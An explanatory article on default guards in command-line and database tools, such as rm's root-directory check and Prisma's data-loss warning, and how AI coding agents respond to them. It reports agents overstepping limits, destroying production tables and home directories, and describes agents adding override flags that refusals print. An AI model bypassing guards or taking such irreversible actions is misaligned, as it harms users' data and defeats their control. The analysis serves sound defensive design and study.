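# Safe defaults in command-line tools and database interfaces, and whether they stop AI agents

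## How a tool refuses a command, and how an agent reads the refusal

Many command-line tools and database programs have safe defaults, which are settings that make a program refuse to do something destructive until the user asks for it in a special way. The usual Linux command for deleting files will not wipe the whole file system by default, MySQL can refuse a deletion that would affect every row of a table, and code-hosting services can reject an upload that would overwrite a team's shared history. Each of these checks is a guard, meaning that it refuses a destructive operation unless some condition holds. A default is what a tool does without instructions from the user on the point, so a guard that is on by default protects even people who have never heard of it.

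Programmers wrote most of these guards for a person who would read the refusal, hesitate and check. Agents now run many of the same commands. An agent is an AI model that runs commands, reads their output, including any refusal, and chooses the next command. After a refusal it may stop, ask somebody, or repeat the command with the guard switched off, depending partly on the model and partly on how the guard works.

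### The parts of a command

A shell is a program that takes typed text and starts other programs. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems defines a command as a directive to the shell to perform a particular task (The Open Group, 2024). In `rm notes.txt`, `rm` is the name of the command and `notes.txt` is an argument that specifies the file to delete.

Options, or flags, are arguments that change how a program behaves instead of naming what it works on. They begin with a hyphen. The GNU project, which writes the basic tools on most Linux systems, added long flags made of two hyphens and a name, usually one to three words long, as GNU's *Argument Syntax* explains. `--force` is probably the best known. An override flag makes a tool skip one of its guards.

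Programs also take instructions from environment variables, which are pieces of text in the form `NAME=value` that a program receives when it starts. It passes a copy of them to any program it starts. Google's command-line agent sets `GEMINI_CLI=1` for every command it runs, which lets other programs detect that an agent started them, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*. The Linux manual page *environ(7)* describes setting a variable either in front of a single command, which affects only that command, or in the shell, where every later command inherits it. Some tools accept an override as an environment variable, and an override set in the shell stays in force after the command that needed it has finished.

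A program can write text to two channels, standard output for results and standard error for warnings and error messages. A terminal shows the two mixed together. The utilities volume of the Open Group standard (2024) leaves the format of most error messages open, so the tool's author decides how a refusal is worded.

When a program finishes, it returns a number called the exit code. Zero means success, and any number from 1 to 255 means failure. GNU's *Exit Status* explains that failure gets many numbers because there are many ways to fail and only one way to succeed. However, most of GNU's basic tools return 1 for nearly any failure, according to GNU's *Exit status*, so a guard's refusal and a misspelt file name can produce the same code and differ only in the text the program prints.

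Using a database involves two programs, a server and a client, which may run on different machines. The server holds the data. The user runs the client, which the PostgreSQL glossary defines as any process, possibly remote, that connects to the database and so opens a session. The session lasts until the client disconnects. During it, the client sends statements in SQL, the language most databases use, and the server sends back rows or an error. Some settings last only for the session, so a guard that one client turns on for its own session does not apply to the next client that connects.

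### One refusal, step by step

Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases. Before Prisma 8, a file in the project described the tables, and the command `prisma db push` changed the database to match the file. Suppose a programmer deletes the line for a phone-number column from the file and then runs `prisma db push` as a step in an automated job.

The program connects to the database, compares the tables with the file, and finds that it would have to drop the column. It then checks whether this would destroy data. The column is full of phone numbers, so the program leaves the database unchanged and prints a warning. At a terminal, it could ask a yes-or-no question. An automated job runs with no terminal attached (non-interactive execution), so nobody can answer. The program stops with an error and a non-zero exit code, and the job halts. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*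 (Madden, 2026) quotes the error text: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings".

The programmer can now put the line back, copy the numbers somewhere else first, or decide that nobody needs them and run the command again with the flag. Using the flag is usually right on a development database of invented test rows, which is why it exists. But the guard checks only whether data would disappear. It does not distinguish test data from a company's customer records, so the person reading the message has to know which it is.

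### The same refusal inside an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and other coding agents work in much the same way. A program on the user's machine, often called the harness, combines the user's request and standing instructions into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of rounds, and the user need not see any of them.

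In that loop, the model requests `prisma db push`, the harness runs it, and Prisma's refusal, including the warning and the sentence containing the flag, is added to the end of the prompt. Nothing else happens before the next request to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) calls that request the decision step, because the model then decides whether to repeat the call, change it, do something else or answer in words. A person might pause to wonder which database this is, but the loop has no fixed place for that pause, so the model checks only if it chooses checking as its next action.

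The harness determines how much of the refusal reaches the model. Google's Gemini CLI returns the output, the error text and the exit code. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation merges standard output and standard error into one text and returns only that, without the exit code. Anthropic also provides a marker for failed calls, but the developer's program has to set it. If a program uses the sample code and doesn't set the marker, the model can tell that a guard stopped the command only from the wording of the message.

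Agents run in a loop so that they can read an error and try again, and one that gave up at every non-zero exit code would be close to useless. Gemini CLI's tutorial *Execute shell commands* shows the agent running a project's tests, reading the failures and starting to fix the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real coding sessions, found that mistakes in operating the environment, such as wrong paths and malformed commands, made up only 2.87% of the failures it catalogued. Agents corrected about a fifth of those mistakes themselves, often because the shell's output exposed the error at once.

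A tool reports a refusal in the same form as an ordinary mistake. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. A dropped connection is transient, and the agent should repeat the call if repeating it is safe. An empty field is fixable, and the agent should call again with the value named in the error message. A denied permission is unrecoverable, and the agent should stop and tell the user. A refusal that prints its own override flag looks like a fixable error, because it includes a specific change that will make the command succeed. But the tool's author may well have meant something closer to an unrecoverable error, where the agent stops and lets a person decide.

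Some evidence suggests that agents take such text at face value. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 150 widely used servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of 3,001 error messages, 949 included a next step for the caller, and the five OpenAI models they tested generally followed such steps. But the experiment covered failures such as expired logins and rate limits, not guards on destructive commands, so it doesn't show how often an agent uses an override when data is at stake.

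Madden writes more bluntly that an agent wants a successful exit code and so follows the instructions in the error message. This is a guess about motive, and Madden made it while announcing a version of Prisma whose selling point is that it removes the most dangerous commands. But the quoted error messages are solid evidence that tools print instructions for bypassing their own guards.

### Questions to ask of any guard

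Guards that produce similar messages can differ greatly in what they prevent. The six questions below cover most of the differences, with answers for the Prisma check just described.

| Question | Answer for `prisma db push` before Prisma 8 |
| --- | --- |
| What does the guard check? | Whether the change would destroy data, but not whose data |
| Where does it run? | In the client |
| Is it on by default? | Yes |
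| Who can switch it off? | Anyone who can run the command |
| Does the refusal include the way past it? | Yes, the exact flag |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | Only from a backup |

Where a guard runs matters more for agents than for people. A client-side guard, such as the Prisma check, runs in the program that the user or agent controls. The database server behind Prisma has no such check and would drop the column if a different client sent the instruction. A server-side guard belongs to the remote service that holds the data and applies to every request, whichever program sent it. One example is a protected branch, a line of development on which the hosting service refuses certain operations, such as deletion. The service will still refuse them whichever version of git the agent runs and whatever flags it uses.

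Madden concedes that no client-side guard, however well designed, can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Such guards are still useful, because most accidents happen through normal use of the tool, where the guard can intervene.

A server-side guard has a different weak point. Somebody must be able to change the rule, and an agent working under an administrator's account can do so. The rule can be relied on only against agents that lack this permission, so assessing a guard requires knowing what the agent's account may do as well as where the guard runs.

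Defaults can differ even within one family of tools. GNU's `rm` refuses to delete the root directory unless the user overrides it, but the GNU commands that change file permissions and ownership have the same protection off by default.

Overrides also differ in how much they permit. `--accept-data-loss` is a blanket override that accepts whatever the command destroys, whether that is one empty column or forty tables. Itemised approval accepts only changes that the tool has listed beforehand. According to Madden, the replacement command in Prisma 8, `db update`, works this way. Without a terminal, it refuses and returns a list of the operations that would destroy data, and its `-y` flag accepts only the operations in the current plan. This permits less than a blanket override, but an agent that adds `-y` on its first attempt would still be accepting a plan it has not read. The list therefore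 helps only if the agent reads it before adding the flag.

Prisma's documentation for an older command that empties the database describes a guard meant specifically for agents. When the tool detects an agent, it refuses to run the command and instructs the agent to explain the danger and get the user's explicit consent. The agent then lifts the guard itself by setting an environment variable. The design involves the user in the decision, but it relies on the agent to ask.

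The last question, whether the data can be recovered, can matter more than the others. Some services use soft deletion, which marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time, called the retention period. An override that deletes a table is an hour's inconvenience on such a service, but it could ruin the business if the service keeps nothing.

### Two senses in which an agent learns an override

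People who watch agents work sometimes remark that the agent has "learned" to use `--force`. This can mean two quite different things.

In the first kind of learning, the agent reads the flag during the session. The refusal, which includes the flag, enters the prompt, and the agent uses the flag in its next command. The model itself hasn't changed, so the information is gone in a new session with an empty prompt. Evidence for this kind of learning is easy to get, because the transcript shows the refusal first and the flag after it.

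In the second, the model acquires a habit in training, the process that sets its internal weights. Such a model might add an override flag on the first attempt, before any tool has refused a command. Training can shape how models use tools. Anthropic builds the input format of its shell tool into the model, so developers need not supply one, and Xu and Wu cite work in which training models to diagnose failed calls made them better at recovering. Training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly also reward using `--force`, but neither example concerns overriding guards, so they don't show that this happens.

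A transcript in which the agent reads a flag and then uses it is not evidence for the second claim. Even using the flag on the first attempt is ambiguous, because the model may know it from the tool's manual, or the prompt may include a project instructions file that mentions it. A better test would count first-attempt overrides in sessions where nothing in the prompt mentions the flag, and compare versions of a model before and after a particular stage of training. Running the agent against a made-up tool with an invented flag would isolate the other sense, because no model can have seen that flag before.

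Rewording an error message, or removing the flag from it, changes only what the model reads, so it won't stop the model from adding the flag unprompted. Preventing that requires retraining the model or putting the guard where the flag has no effect.

### Accidents and attacks

These guards exist to prevent accidents by people and agents doing legitimately requested work. A check that can be turned off with one documented flag was never meant to stop an intruder, or an agent following an intruder's instructions. Protecting against those threats is a separate subject and requires other tools.

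A case from July 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, is typical of the accidents. A developer gave a coding agent access to the live database of a personal project and left it to repair the schema, which describes the database's tables. By the developer's account, the agent ran a Prisma command that needs a disposable scratch database, but gave it the live database's address. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Madden notes that the tool wiped its scratch database at the start of every run without prompting, so the agent had no refusal to read or guard to override. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

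## Trusting the user or protecting the user: the dispute over Unix defaults

The programmers who wrote the Prisma check would rather interrupt a job than lose a column. The programmers who wrote Unix, the 1970s operating system from which Linux takes most of its basic commands, usually made the opposite choice. A Unix command does what the user typed, at once and without comment. Users have argued about that choice since at least 1981, and much of the current debate about agents repeats their arguments.

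### The case for trust

Part of the case is technical. *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, a 1977 conference paper by Dennis Ritchie, who built Unix with Ken Thompson, connects the terseness of Unix programs with the way people combine them. The program `who` prints one line for each logged-in user, and `wc` counts lines. The vertical bar in `who | wc` sends the output of `who` to `wc`, which gives the number of users. If `who` printed a heading, the count would be wrong. If `wc` always asked whether to count lines or words, the pair would not work at all, because the input to `wc` comes from `who` and not from a person at a keyboard.

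The need to combine programs is a good argument against commands that stop to ask questions, but a weaker one against commands that refuse to run. Ritchie says that a Unix command that lacks a required argument prints at most a one-line usage summary and stops. A safety check that writes one line to standard error and returns a non-zero exit code behaves the same way. So the need to combine programs doesn't by itself explain why `rm` should delete whatever the user names.

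The rest of the case for trusting the user is about expertise. A well-known saying holds that Unix doesn't stop people from doing stupid things because that would also stop them from doing clever things. LINFO lists its author as unknown but notes that it is usually attributed to a Doug Gwyn. Andrew Hohenstein argued more bluntly in 2009 in *rm does not preserve root by default*, a thread on Launchpad, the bug tracker of the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Hohenstein objected to the guard that stops `rm` from deleting the root directory, arguing that users already state their intention by typing `-f`, that thousands of other commands can wreck a system just as thoroughly, and that constant warnings condition people to click OK without reading. Hohenstein also wrote that anyone who runs a data-destroying script without proofreading it "deserves what they get".

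Both men assumed that backups existed. Hohenstein made one every day, and Ritchie said that frequent backups guarded against disaster. Ritchie also reported that the system itself had ruined only three or four files on his machine in a year, a negligible number compared with those that users removed or overwrote by accident.

### The case for protection

The psychologist Donald Norman published "The Trouble with UNIX" in the trade magazine *Datamation* in November 1981. Gwyn (1981), in *Important article about UNIX*, told a mailing list of Unix programmers that the article was very critical of the user interface and mentioned a rebuttal by Mike Lesk. Norman wanted consistency, simple models and aids to memory. Nowicki (1981), in *Misunderstanding about Unix*, had responded to a draft that summer, agreeing that these were obviously good but complaining that Norman overlooked that each level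 of a system has its own user interface.

Nowicki's objection fits `rm` well, because people and scripts both run the command and get the same default. A confirmation prompt that suits a person at a keyboard can break a script.

*The UNIX-HATERS Handbook* (1994), a collection of complaints by exasperated users, devotes several pages to `rm`. Its best technical point is that `rm` cannot distinguish `rm *` from a command in which the user typed every file name, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of all the files in the directory before it starts `rm`. DOS could make the distinction, and asked for confirmation of `del *.*`. Under Unix, a stray space can change `rm *.bak`, which deletes the backup copies, into `rm * .bak`, which deletes every file in the directory.

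Ritchie had praised the same arrangement, using the same command as an example. Because the shell expands the asterisk, the code to do so exists only once, every program treats patterns alike, and the delete command only has to accept a list of names. But the command never receives the original pattern, which a guard would need. GNU *rm* has a partial substitute, the `-I` option, which is off by default and asks once before deleting more than three files or a whole directory tree.

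Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made a more formal argument in 1975, in a set of design principles for protecting information in computers. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. This makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice, because they usually lock out somebody who should have had access, and that person complains. When a system allows access by default, a mistake lets in somebody who should have stayed out, and nobody may notice.

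Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about permission to read or change information. Their definition of protection expressly excluded features that only prevent mistakes, and a guard on `rm` is such a feature. So their principle doesn't settle what `rm` should do when a user is entitled to delete the files. But the difference between the two kinds of error still matters for `rm`. A wrongful refusal is visible and usually delays the user by a minute, whereas a wrongful deletion may not be noticed until weeks later. By the same principle, the root-directory guard is weak because it forbids one target and permits everything else. Hohenstein, on the opposite side of the dispute, makes the same criticism in the remark about thousands of other commands.

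The Launchpad thread suggests that experts need protection too. A user with more than ten years of Linux experience meant to store a directory's name in a variable, `f`, and then delete that directory with `rm -rf $f/`, but left out the semicolon between the two steps. Without the semicolon, the shell applies the assignment only to the `rm` command and fills in `$f` before the assignment takes effect. The variable was still empty, so the command became `rm -rf /`. The error is easy to miss at a glance, so saying that the user should have proofread the command is a rather weak defence of the default.

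### Why `--one-file-system` stays off

Linux presents all storage as a single tree of directories. Mounting attaches a disk or network drive at some point in the tree, and a bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place. When `rm` deletes a directory recursively, it also deletes the contents of anything mounted inside it. With the option `--one-file-system`, it skips any directory that is on a different file system from the directory named in the command.

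GNU describes the accident that the option can prevent. A programmer builds software inside a chroot, a directory tree that stands in for a complete system, and bind-mounts `/home` into it for convenience. Later the programmer forgets to detach `/home`, deletes the chroot with `rm -rf`, and loses everything under `/home` too. *Bind mounts are Evil(TM)* (Courtès, 2008) describes a similar accident. A program had failed to detach a bind mount earlier that morning, so when Courtès cleared some leftover chroot directories out of `/tmp`, `rm` followed the mount into the directory that held the machine's installed software, and Courtès began to see "Command not found".

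In *Bricking systems using rm*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, ms_43 (2016) wanted the option on by default because people kept unexpectedly emptying network drives with `rm -r`. In the same discussion, josh (2016) agreed that it probably should be, but thought that, unlike the root-directory guard, this change might break real scripts.

Making `rm` skip other disks by default could break working scripts. For example, a nightly job might empty `/srv/cache`, where one directory sits on a separate disk because the cache outgrew the first one. The script has worked for nine years, but after an update `rm` skips the separate disk and reports a failure. Either the script halts there and the later steps never run, or it carries on and the disk fills up a few weeks later. The owner changed nothing and could reasonably blame GNU. The guard against deleting the root directory could break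 very few scripts, because hardly any delete it on purpose.

Unsafe defaults probably last in large part because maintainers want to avoid blame. A maintainer who changes a default is blamed for every script that breaks, while one who leaves it alone can point to the manual when somebody loses a home directory. The people a safer default would save don't know it, so they don't write to the maintainer to support the change.

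Backward compatibility can also preserve safer behaviour, if that behaviour came first. A GNU bug log (2013) records a request that `rm` delete empty directories without a special option. Pádraig Brady, a maintainer, declined, citing backward compatibility and the POSIX standard, so `rm` remained slightly more cautious than the user wanted.

Even new protections tend to be off by default. `--one-file-system` doesn't protect a mounted directory that the user names directly, because `rm` then stays on that directory's file system. Brady (2018), in *RFC*, proposed `--preserve-root=all` to close this gap. Brady thought it unusual to delete a whole file system with `rm`, which suggests that making the new protection the default would have broken few scripts. But the request had been for an option that people could enable with an alias, and users still have to specify it.

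Careful people therefore have to opt in by hand. Levsen, in *reproducible Debian*, replaced `rm -r` with `rm -r --one-file-system` throughout a set of test scripts. One reply to josh asked for a one-letter version of the option, so that people would type `rm -rfo` out of habit. Both ideas mainly help people who already know about the danger.

The option also fails to prevent some of the accidents that make people want it. Moschny (2011), in *stop rm at same-dev bind mounts*, tested it on a small example just after losing about three quarters of a system to `rm`. The command crossed a bind mount and deleted the file on the other side, because the option compares device numbers, and a bind mount from elsewhere on the same disk has the same number as its surroundings. Turning the option on for everyone would therefore break some scripts without preventing all of these accidents, which makes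 the maintainers' caution easier to defend.

### The `rm -i` alias

Many users have tried to change the default with an alias, a shell shortcut that replaces one command word with other text. The alias `rm='rm -i'` makes every `rm` the user types run as `rm -i`, which asks before deleting each file. *Ext2fs Undeletion*, a guide to recovering deleted files on Linux, notes that the Red Hat distribution set up this alias by default.

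Scripts do not inherit the `rm -i` alias because aliases, unlike environment variables, stay inside the shell. According to GNU's *Aliases*, Bash also ignores aliases when it runs non-interactively, unless `expand_aliases` is on. This is safer for existing scripts, because `rm -i` skips a file without reporting failure if it gets no affirmative answer, and an unattended script could continue as if the files were gone.

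An agent is often in the same position as a script. If its harness starts a non-interactive shell for each command, the agent gets plain `rm`, even if the machine's owner has had the alias for years and believes that `rm` always prompts for confirmation.

The alias also fails to protect interactive users when they run `rm -rf`, the form of the command that can delete the most. The shell expands `rm -rf build` to `rm -i -rf build`, and because the later of `-i` and `-f` overrides the earlier, `rm` deletes the directory without prompting.

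Some experienced users consider the alias harmful. Protin (1991), in *unix undelete*, told readers never to make `rm` safer than the real program, because people get used to the safer version and then do serious damage on a machine without it. Protin advised giving the safe command another name, such as `del`. Although the *Handbook* is scathing about `rm`, it reprints similar warnings and accepts that the experts are right on this point, because patching one command gives people a confidence that the rest of the system doesn't justify.

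### When the caller is an agent

The argument for trust assumes a user who knows the situation and suffers the consequences when something goes wrong. That fairly described Ritchie's colleagues, who shared machines in such an open environment that their software tended to create files anyone could overwrite. Users who suffer the consequences of a mistake can also learn from it. The Ubuntu user who forgot the semicolon became much more paranoid about `rm` and now always stops before pressing Enter.

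"An expert should not have to argue with a tool" makes sense for somebody who knows both the tool and the machine, but an agent often knows only the tool. It may know the options of `rm` better than most people do, but it knows about the machine only what the prompt contains and what it looks up. If `/home` is mounted inside a build directory and the agent deletes that directory without checking, the owner loses the files. The agent will be no more careful in the next session unless somebody adds a warning to its instructions.

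Backward compatibility is also a weaker objection when an agent runs the command. A nine-year-old script cannot adapt when `rm` starts skipping a directory, but an agent can read the message and work out what happened. An agent also doesn't need a one-letter option, since a long name is little burden to it. But agents and old scripts call the same `rm`, so a default chosen for one applies to the other.

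Defenders of trust can still make a strong case that callers learn to use the override when a tool blocks legitimate work. Suppose a guard stops a hundred commands a month and ninety-eight of them are fine. People stop reading the message. Somebody adds the override flag to the team's scripts, and then to the instructions file its agents read, and the two dangerous commands run with the rest. Hohenstein made much the same point about dialog boxes, and `rm -rf` looks like an example, since many people type the `f` without thinking about what it turns off.

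In practice, this reply is a better argument for narrow guards than for no guards. Refusing to delete the root directory interrupts almost nobody, so the override is rarely needed and its use by a person or agent is conspicuous. Making `--one-file-system` the default is harder to judge because josh didn't estimate how many scripts it would break. Searching public scripts for recursive deletions that cross file systems on purpose would help more than further argument about philosophy.

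In 2026, Madden argued for protecting the user, saying that when an agent destroys a database, the tool has failed. In Madden's view, database tools have for decades been designed for users who know what they are doing, and users have been blamed for any loss. Madden argues that this was hard on beginners and is now hard on agents, which make the same mistakes faster. Prisma also sells hosted databases, which Madden's post promotes, so the company has a commercial interest in blaming older tools.

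The argument is nonetheless convincing for older versions of Prisma, which suggested wiping the database whenever it got into a state they could not manage. A user or agent who followed that suggestion was trusting the tool, and respect for expert users does not justify such advice. Prisma could also drop its database-wiping command more easily than GNU could change `rm`, because each project chooses when to move to a new major version of Prisma, while every script on a machine usually shares one `rm`.

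Madden's claim is less convincing for another case in the same post, where an agent that had set out to change a single field dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file contained the address of the live database, and the tool didn't check for that, as a better one might have. But somebody had also put that address where an agent would use it, and Unix's practice of trusting the user only ever worked when the person typing the command knew such things.

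## rm and the root directory

Since 2006, GNU `rm` has refused by default to delete the root directory, `/`, which contains every other file and directory on the machine. But the check applies only to `/` itself, and the agent accidents described below all happened in other directories.

### How the check works

When `rm` starts, it looks up the device number and inode number of `/`. The device number identifies a file system, and the inode number identifies a file or directory within it. Together they identify a directory regardless of the path used to reach it.

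`rm` then works through its operands, the file names on the command line, one at a time. If the command is recursive, meaning it deletes directories and everything inside them, `rm` looks up the same two numbers for each directory named and compares them with those of `/`. If both match, it prints a refusal and goes on to the next operand. The `-f` option, which suppresses ordinary prompts, does not override this check. Labushev (2014) showed this on the mailing list of the Openwall Linux distribution by running `rm -rf /`, which printed "it is dangerous to operate recursively on '/'", followed by "use --no-preserve-root to override this failsafe".

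After refusing to delete `/`, `rm` goes on to the next operand, so it can still delete other files. GNU's test for the guard runs `rm -r file1 / file2` and passes only if the exit code is non-zero and both files are gone. GNU's manual gives the example of a typo, `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, with a stray space after the first slash. Today `rm` would refuse the `/` and then delete `tmp/junk` inside the current directory, if it exists. A person or agent who reads only the refusal could easily miss the deletion.

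Comparing numbers catches more than comparing text. In *Protection from the dreaded "rm -fr /"* (2004), Giorgos Keramidas proposed a guard for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. The first patch in that discussion only checked whether an operand was the text `/`, so it would have missed `//`, which leads to the same directory. However, when it found a match, it stopped the whole command before deleting anything. Michael Reifenberger objected that the patch helped only in the obvious case, and that looking up the real path of every operand would take too long, since the job of `rm` was to delete what it was given as fast as possible. Schultz (2004), in the same thread, saw nothing wrong with forbidding operations that are guaranteed to hurt the user.

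### From Solaris to the POSIX standard

The guard first appeared in Solaris, Sun Microsystems' Unix system. Beck (2004), in *Slash is Safe*, recalls colleagues at Sun exchanging horror stories about `rm -rf /` until one of them asked why they didn't fix `rm`. Beck found the code trivial, but POSIX was a harder problem because it let `rm` refuse only `.` and `..`, the current directory and its parent.

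On 11 March 2003 Beck asked the group that maintains the standard to allow the change. The request, reproduced in a Stack Exchange answer to *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete*, was mainly about scripts. A line such as `rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2` becomes `rm -rf /` if neither variable is set. According to the answer, this kind of mistake had badly affected some Sun customers who misapplied a Solaris patch.

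Some committee members thought `/` deserved no special treatment. Beck's side eventually argued that a recursive delete of `/` would at some point try to delete `.` and `..`, which `rm` could already refuse to do, so the new check only made `rm` refuse sooner. To Beck's amazement, this worked. The group accepted the change in May 2003 for a later edition, and it appeared in POSIX 2008.

GNU added `--preserve-root` and `--no-preserve-root` in November 2003 and released them that December, with the guard off by default. On 31 August 2006, Eggert pointed out in *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX* (2006) that the next standard would require `rm` to refuse to remove the root directory, and that GNU `rm` didn't refuse. Eggert described refusing as the traditional behaviour, citing Solaris 10, although Beck had added it only a few years earlier. Jim Meyering (2006) agreed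 in a reply the next day. Eggert turned the guard on by default on 2 September, and the change was released in version 6.2 on 18 September.

Meyering also explained why the 2006 code repeated the check on directories that `rm` reached further down. A bind mount can make the root directory appear inside the directory being deleted. `rm` would eventually detect the loop, but probably far too late.

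The change was more contentious in FreeBSD. Keramidas wrote the patch the day after Beck's post, and on 4 October 2004 Dag-Erling Smørgrav committed a guard with the log message "Find out how flame-proof my underwear really is." Laier (2004), in *cvs commit*, complained that the message explained nothing, and thought the discussion had favoured making such protections depend on an environment variable. Losh (2004), in the same thread, called the refusal insane. Smørgrav (2004) quoted a message in which Losh asked for its removal, and declined, citing the standards body and other systems that already had the guard.

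FreeBSD at first disabled its guard when the environment variable `POSIXLY_CORRECT` was set, because the POSIX edition then in force didn't allow `rm` to refuse to delete the root directory. POSIX 2008 required the guard, but users who set the variable to get standard behaviour still lost it. A FreeBSD developer corrected this in November 2015, as bapt (2015) explains in *protecting against rm -rf / is now POSIXLY_CORRECT*. By then POSIX required `rm` to print a message and "do nothing more with such operands", which fits GNU's practice of continuing with the remaining operands.

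In October 2016, GNU `rm` stopped accepting shortened forms of `--no-preserve-root`, the option that turns off its protection of the root directory. GNU programs accept any unambiguous beginning of a long option, so `--n` had been enough. Pádraig Brady's patch added a dummy option, `--no-preserve-root-`, identical except for a final hyphen, so every shortened form now matches two options and `rm` rejects it as ambiguous. Brady wanted to make it less likely that somebody would trick a user into typing `--n`. The change matters little for an agent, because the message `rm` prints when it refuses to delete the root directory includes the full option.

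### Why `chmod` and `chown` are unprotected

The commands `chmod`, `chown` and `chgrp`, which change a file's permissions, owner and group, also accept `--preserve-root`, but it is off by default. According to GNU's manual, this is because tradition and POSIX require these commands to operate on `/`. POSIX is also part of the reason the guard is on by default for `rm`.

Danger doesn't explain the difference. The same manual calls these commands arguably more dangerous than `rm` on the root directory, because they work faster and damage more files before an alert user can interrupt them. The files survive, but someone has to work out the previous permissions for thousands of them.

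Even users who passed `--preserve-root` weren't always protected. An entry in GNU's *ChangeLog 2006* from the end of that year records that the option now worked with all three commands, about three years after GNU first released it. The manual suggests putting the option in an alias or a shell function, but an agent would often miss the alias, as it does with `rm -i`.

### What the shell does before `rm` starts

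The guard in `rm` checks whether the root directory is among its operands, but the shell expands asterisks before `rm` runs. A command meant to delete everything on the machine, such as `rm -rf /*`, can therefore reach `rm` as a list of paths like `/bin` and `/etc`, without the root directory itself.

| Command | Operands that `rm` receives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rm -rf /` | `/` | Refusal |
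| `rm -rf "$A/$B"`, both variables empty | `/` | Refusal |
| `rm -rf /*` | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | Deletion |
| `rm -rf "$DIR/"*`, variable empty | The same list | Deletion |
| `rm -rf ~/` | The user's home directory | Deletion |

A command can end up containing `/*` by accident in several ways. The answer to *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete* lists a misspelt variable name, which the shell treats as empty, and a variable whose value ends in a space, so that `$dir/*` splits into a name and a separate `/*`. Tab completion can also cause this split, because the shell adds a space after a completed name if it belongs to a file rather than a directory, and the user may then type `/*` after the space. The shells tcsh and zsh can prompt for confirmation when someone uses `rm` with an asterisk, but nobody is there to answer when a script runs the command.

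The best-known case is a bug in Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games. On 14 January 2015 a Linux user called keyvin filed a report, which Virtual Curiosities reproduces in *It Happened*. keyvin had moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a link in its old place. Steam failed to start, crashed, and reinstalled itself on the next attempt. By then it had deleted every file the user owned from the root directory down, including those on a 3 TB external drive that held the backups. Most of the important files were also in the cloud.

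Two lines of Steam's start-up script caused this. The first was `STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`. It takes the script's path, cuts off the file name, moves to the remaining directory and stores that directory's full path. If the move fails, the shell skips `echo $PWD` and the variable is empty. The second line was `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which becomes `rm -rf "/"*` when the variable is empty.

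Bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) reports that Valve meant the deletion to run as part of a reset option, but users found that it also ran when Steam's data directory was missing. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that the comment above the line read "# Scary!", so a programmer had noticed the danger.

The user was running Ubuntu 14.04, whose `rm` had the root guard on by default. The guard didn't trigger because the asterisk after the slash made the shell pass `rm` the names of items in the root directory instead of `/` itself. Without the asterisk, `rm` would have received `/` and refused, as Beck intended for this sort of script.

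Valve told reporters that it had received "only a handful" of complaints and couldn't reproduce the problem, but had added checks, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. A reader's comment under GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows the test version's fix, which runs the deletion only if the variable isn't empty. A shorter way to write that test is `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`, where `:?` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty or unset. This works well, but the programmer has to remember to add it.

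### Home directories

A home directory holds a user's documents, settings and often all of their work. It is an ordinary directory to `rm`.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude deleted 700 GB from the developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory before Guillemot interrupted it. Guillemot's agents kept leaving junk in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Guillemot asked for a script that would confine each agent to its own folder there and clean up afterwards. In a post quoted by the Hungarian site PCWPlus in *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*, Guillemot wrote that the agent tested its work by running `rm -rf` on the home directory, and that the sandbox didn't work.

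The deletion left `/tmp`, the one place that needed cleaning, intact. PCWPlus reports that Guillemot recovered most of the work from git, the package manager nix and work logs. Both outlets suggest that an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through the job may have contributed to the deletion. The order of events is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

No default in `rm` could have blocked the command, because the target was not `/`. The only guard was one the agent had just written, and the agent tested it on real data. Testing it in a throwaway directory would have exposed the same fault without risking that data.

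Earlier that month, another developer had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent put it in the wrong place, tried to remove it, and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which deleted the user's whole profile folder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`, and the article attributes the mistake to confusion between the two forms. The root guard is even less useful in such a shell than on Linux, because `/` usually stands for the folder where the shell is installed. `rm` would refuse to delete that folder but would accept `/c/`, the entire Windows drive.

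A Mac user's post from December 2025, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, describes a simpler mistake. The user had asked for a clean-up of an old project, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three directories belonged to the project, but the shell replaced `~/` with the path of the home directory. The typo in GNU's manual similarly includes one disastrous target among the intended ones, but here the target was the home directory, which `rm` doesn't check for.

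### Project folders and the 48,000 files

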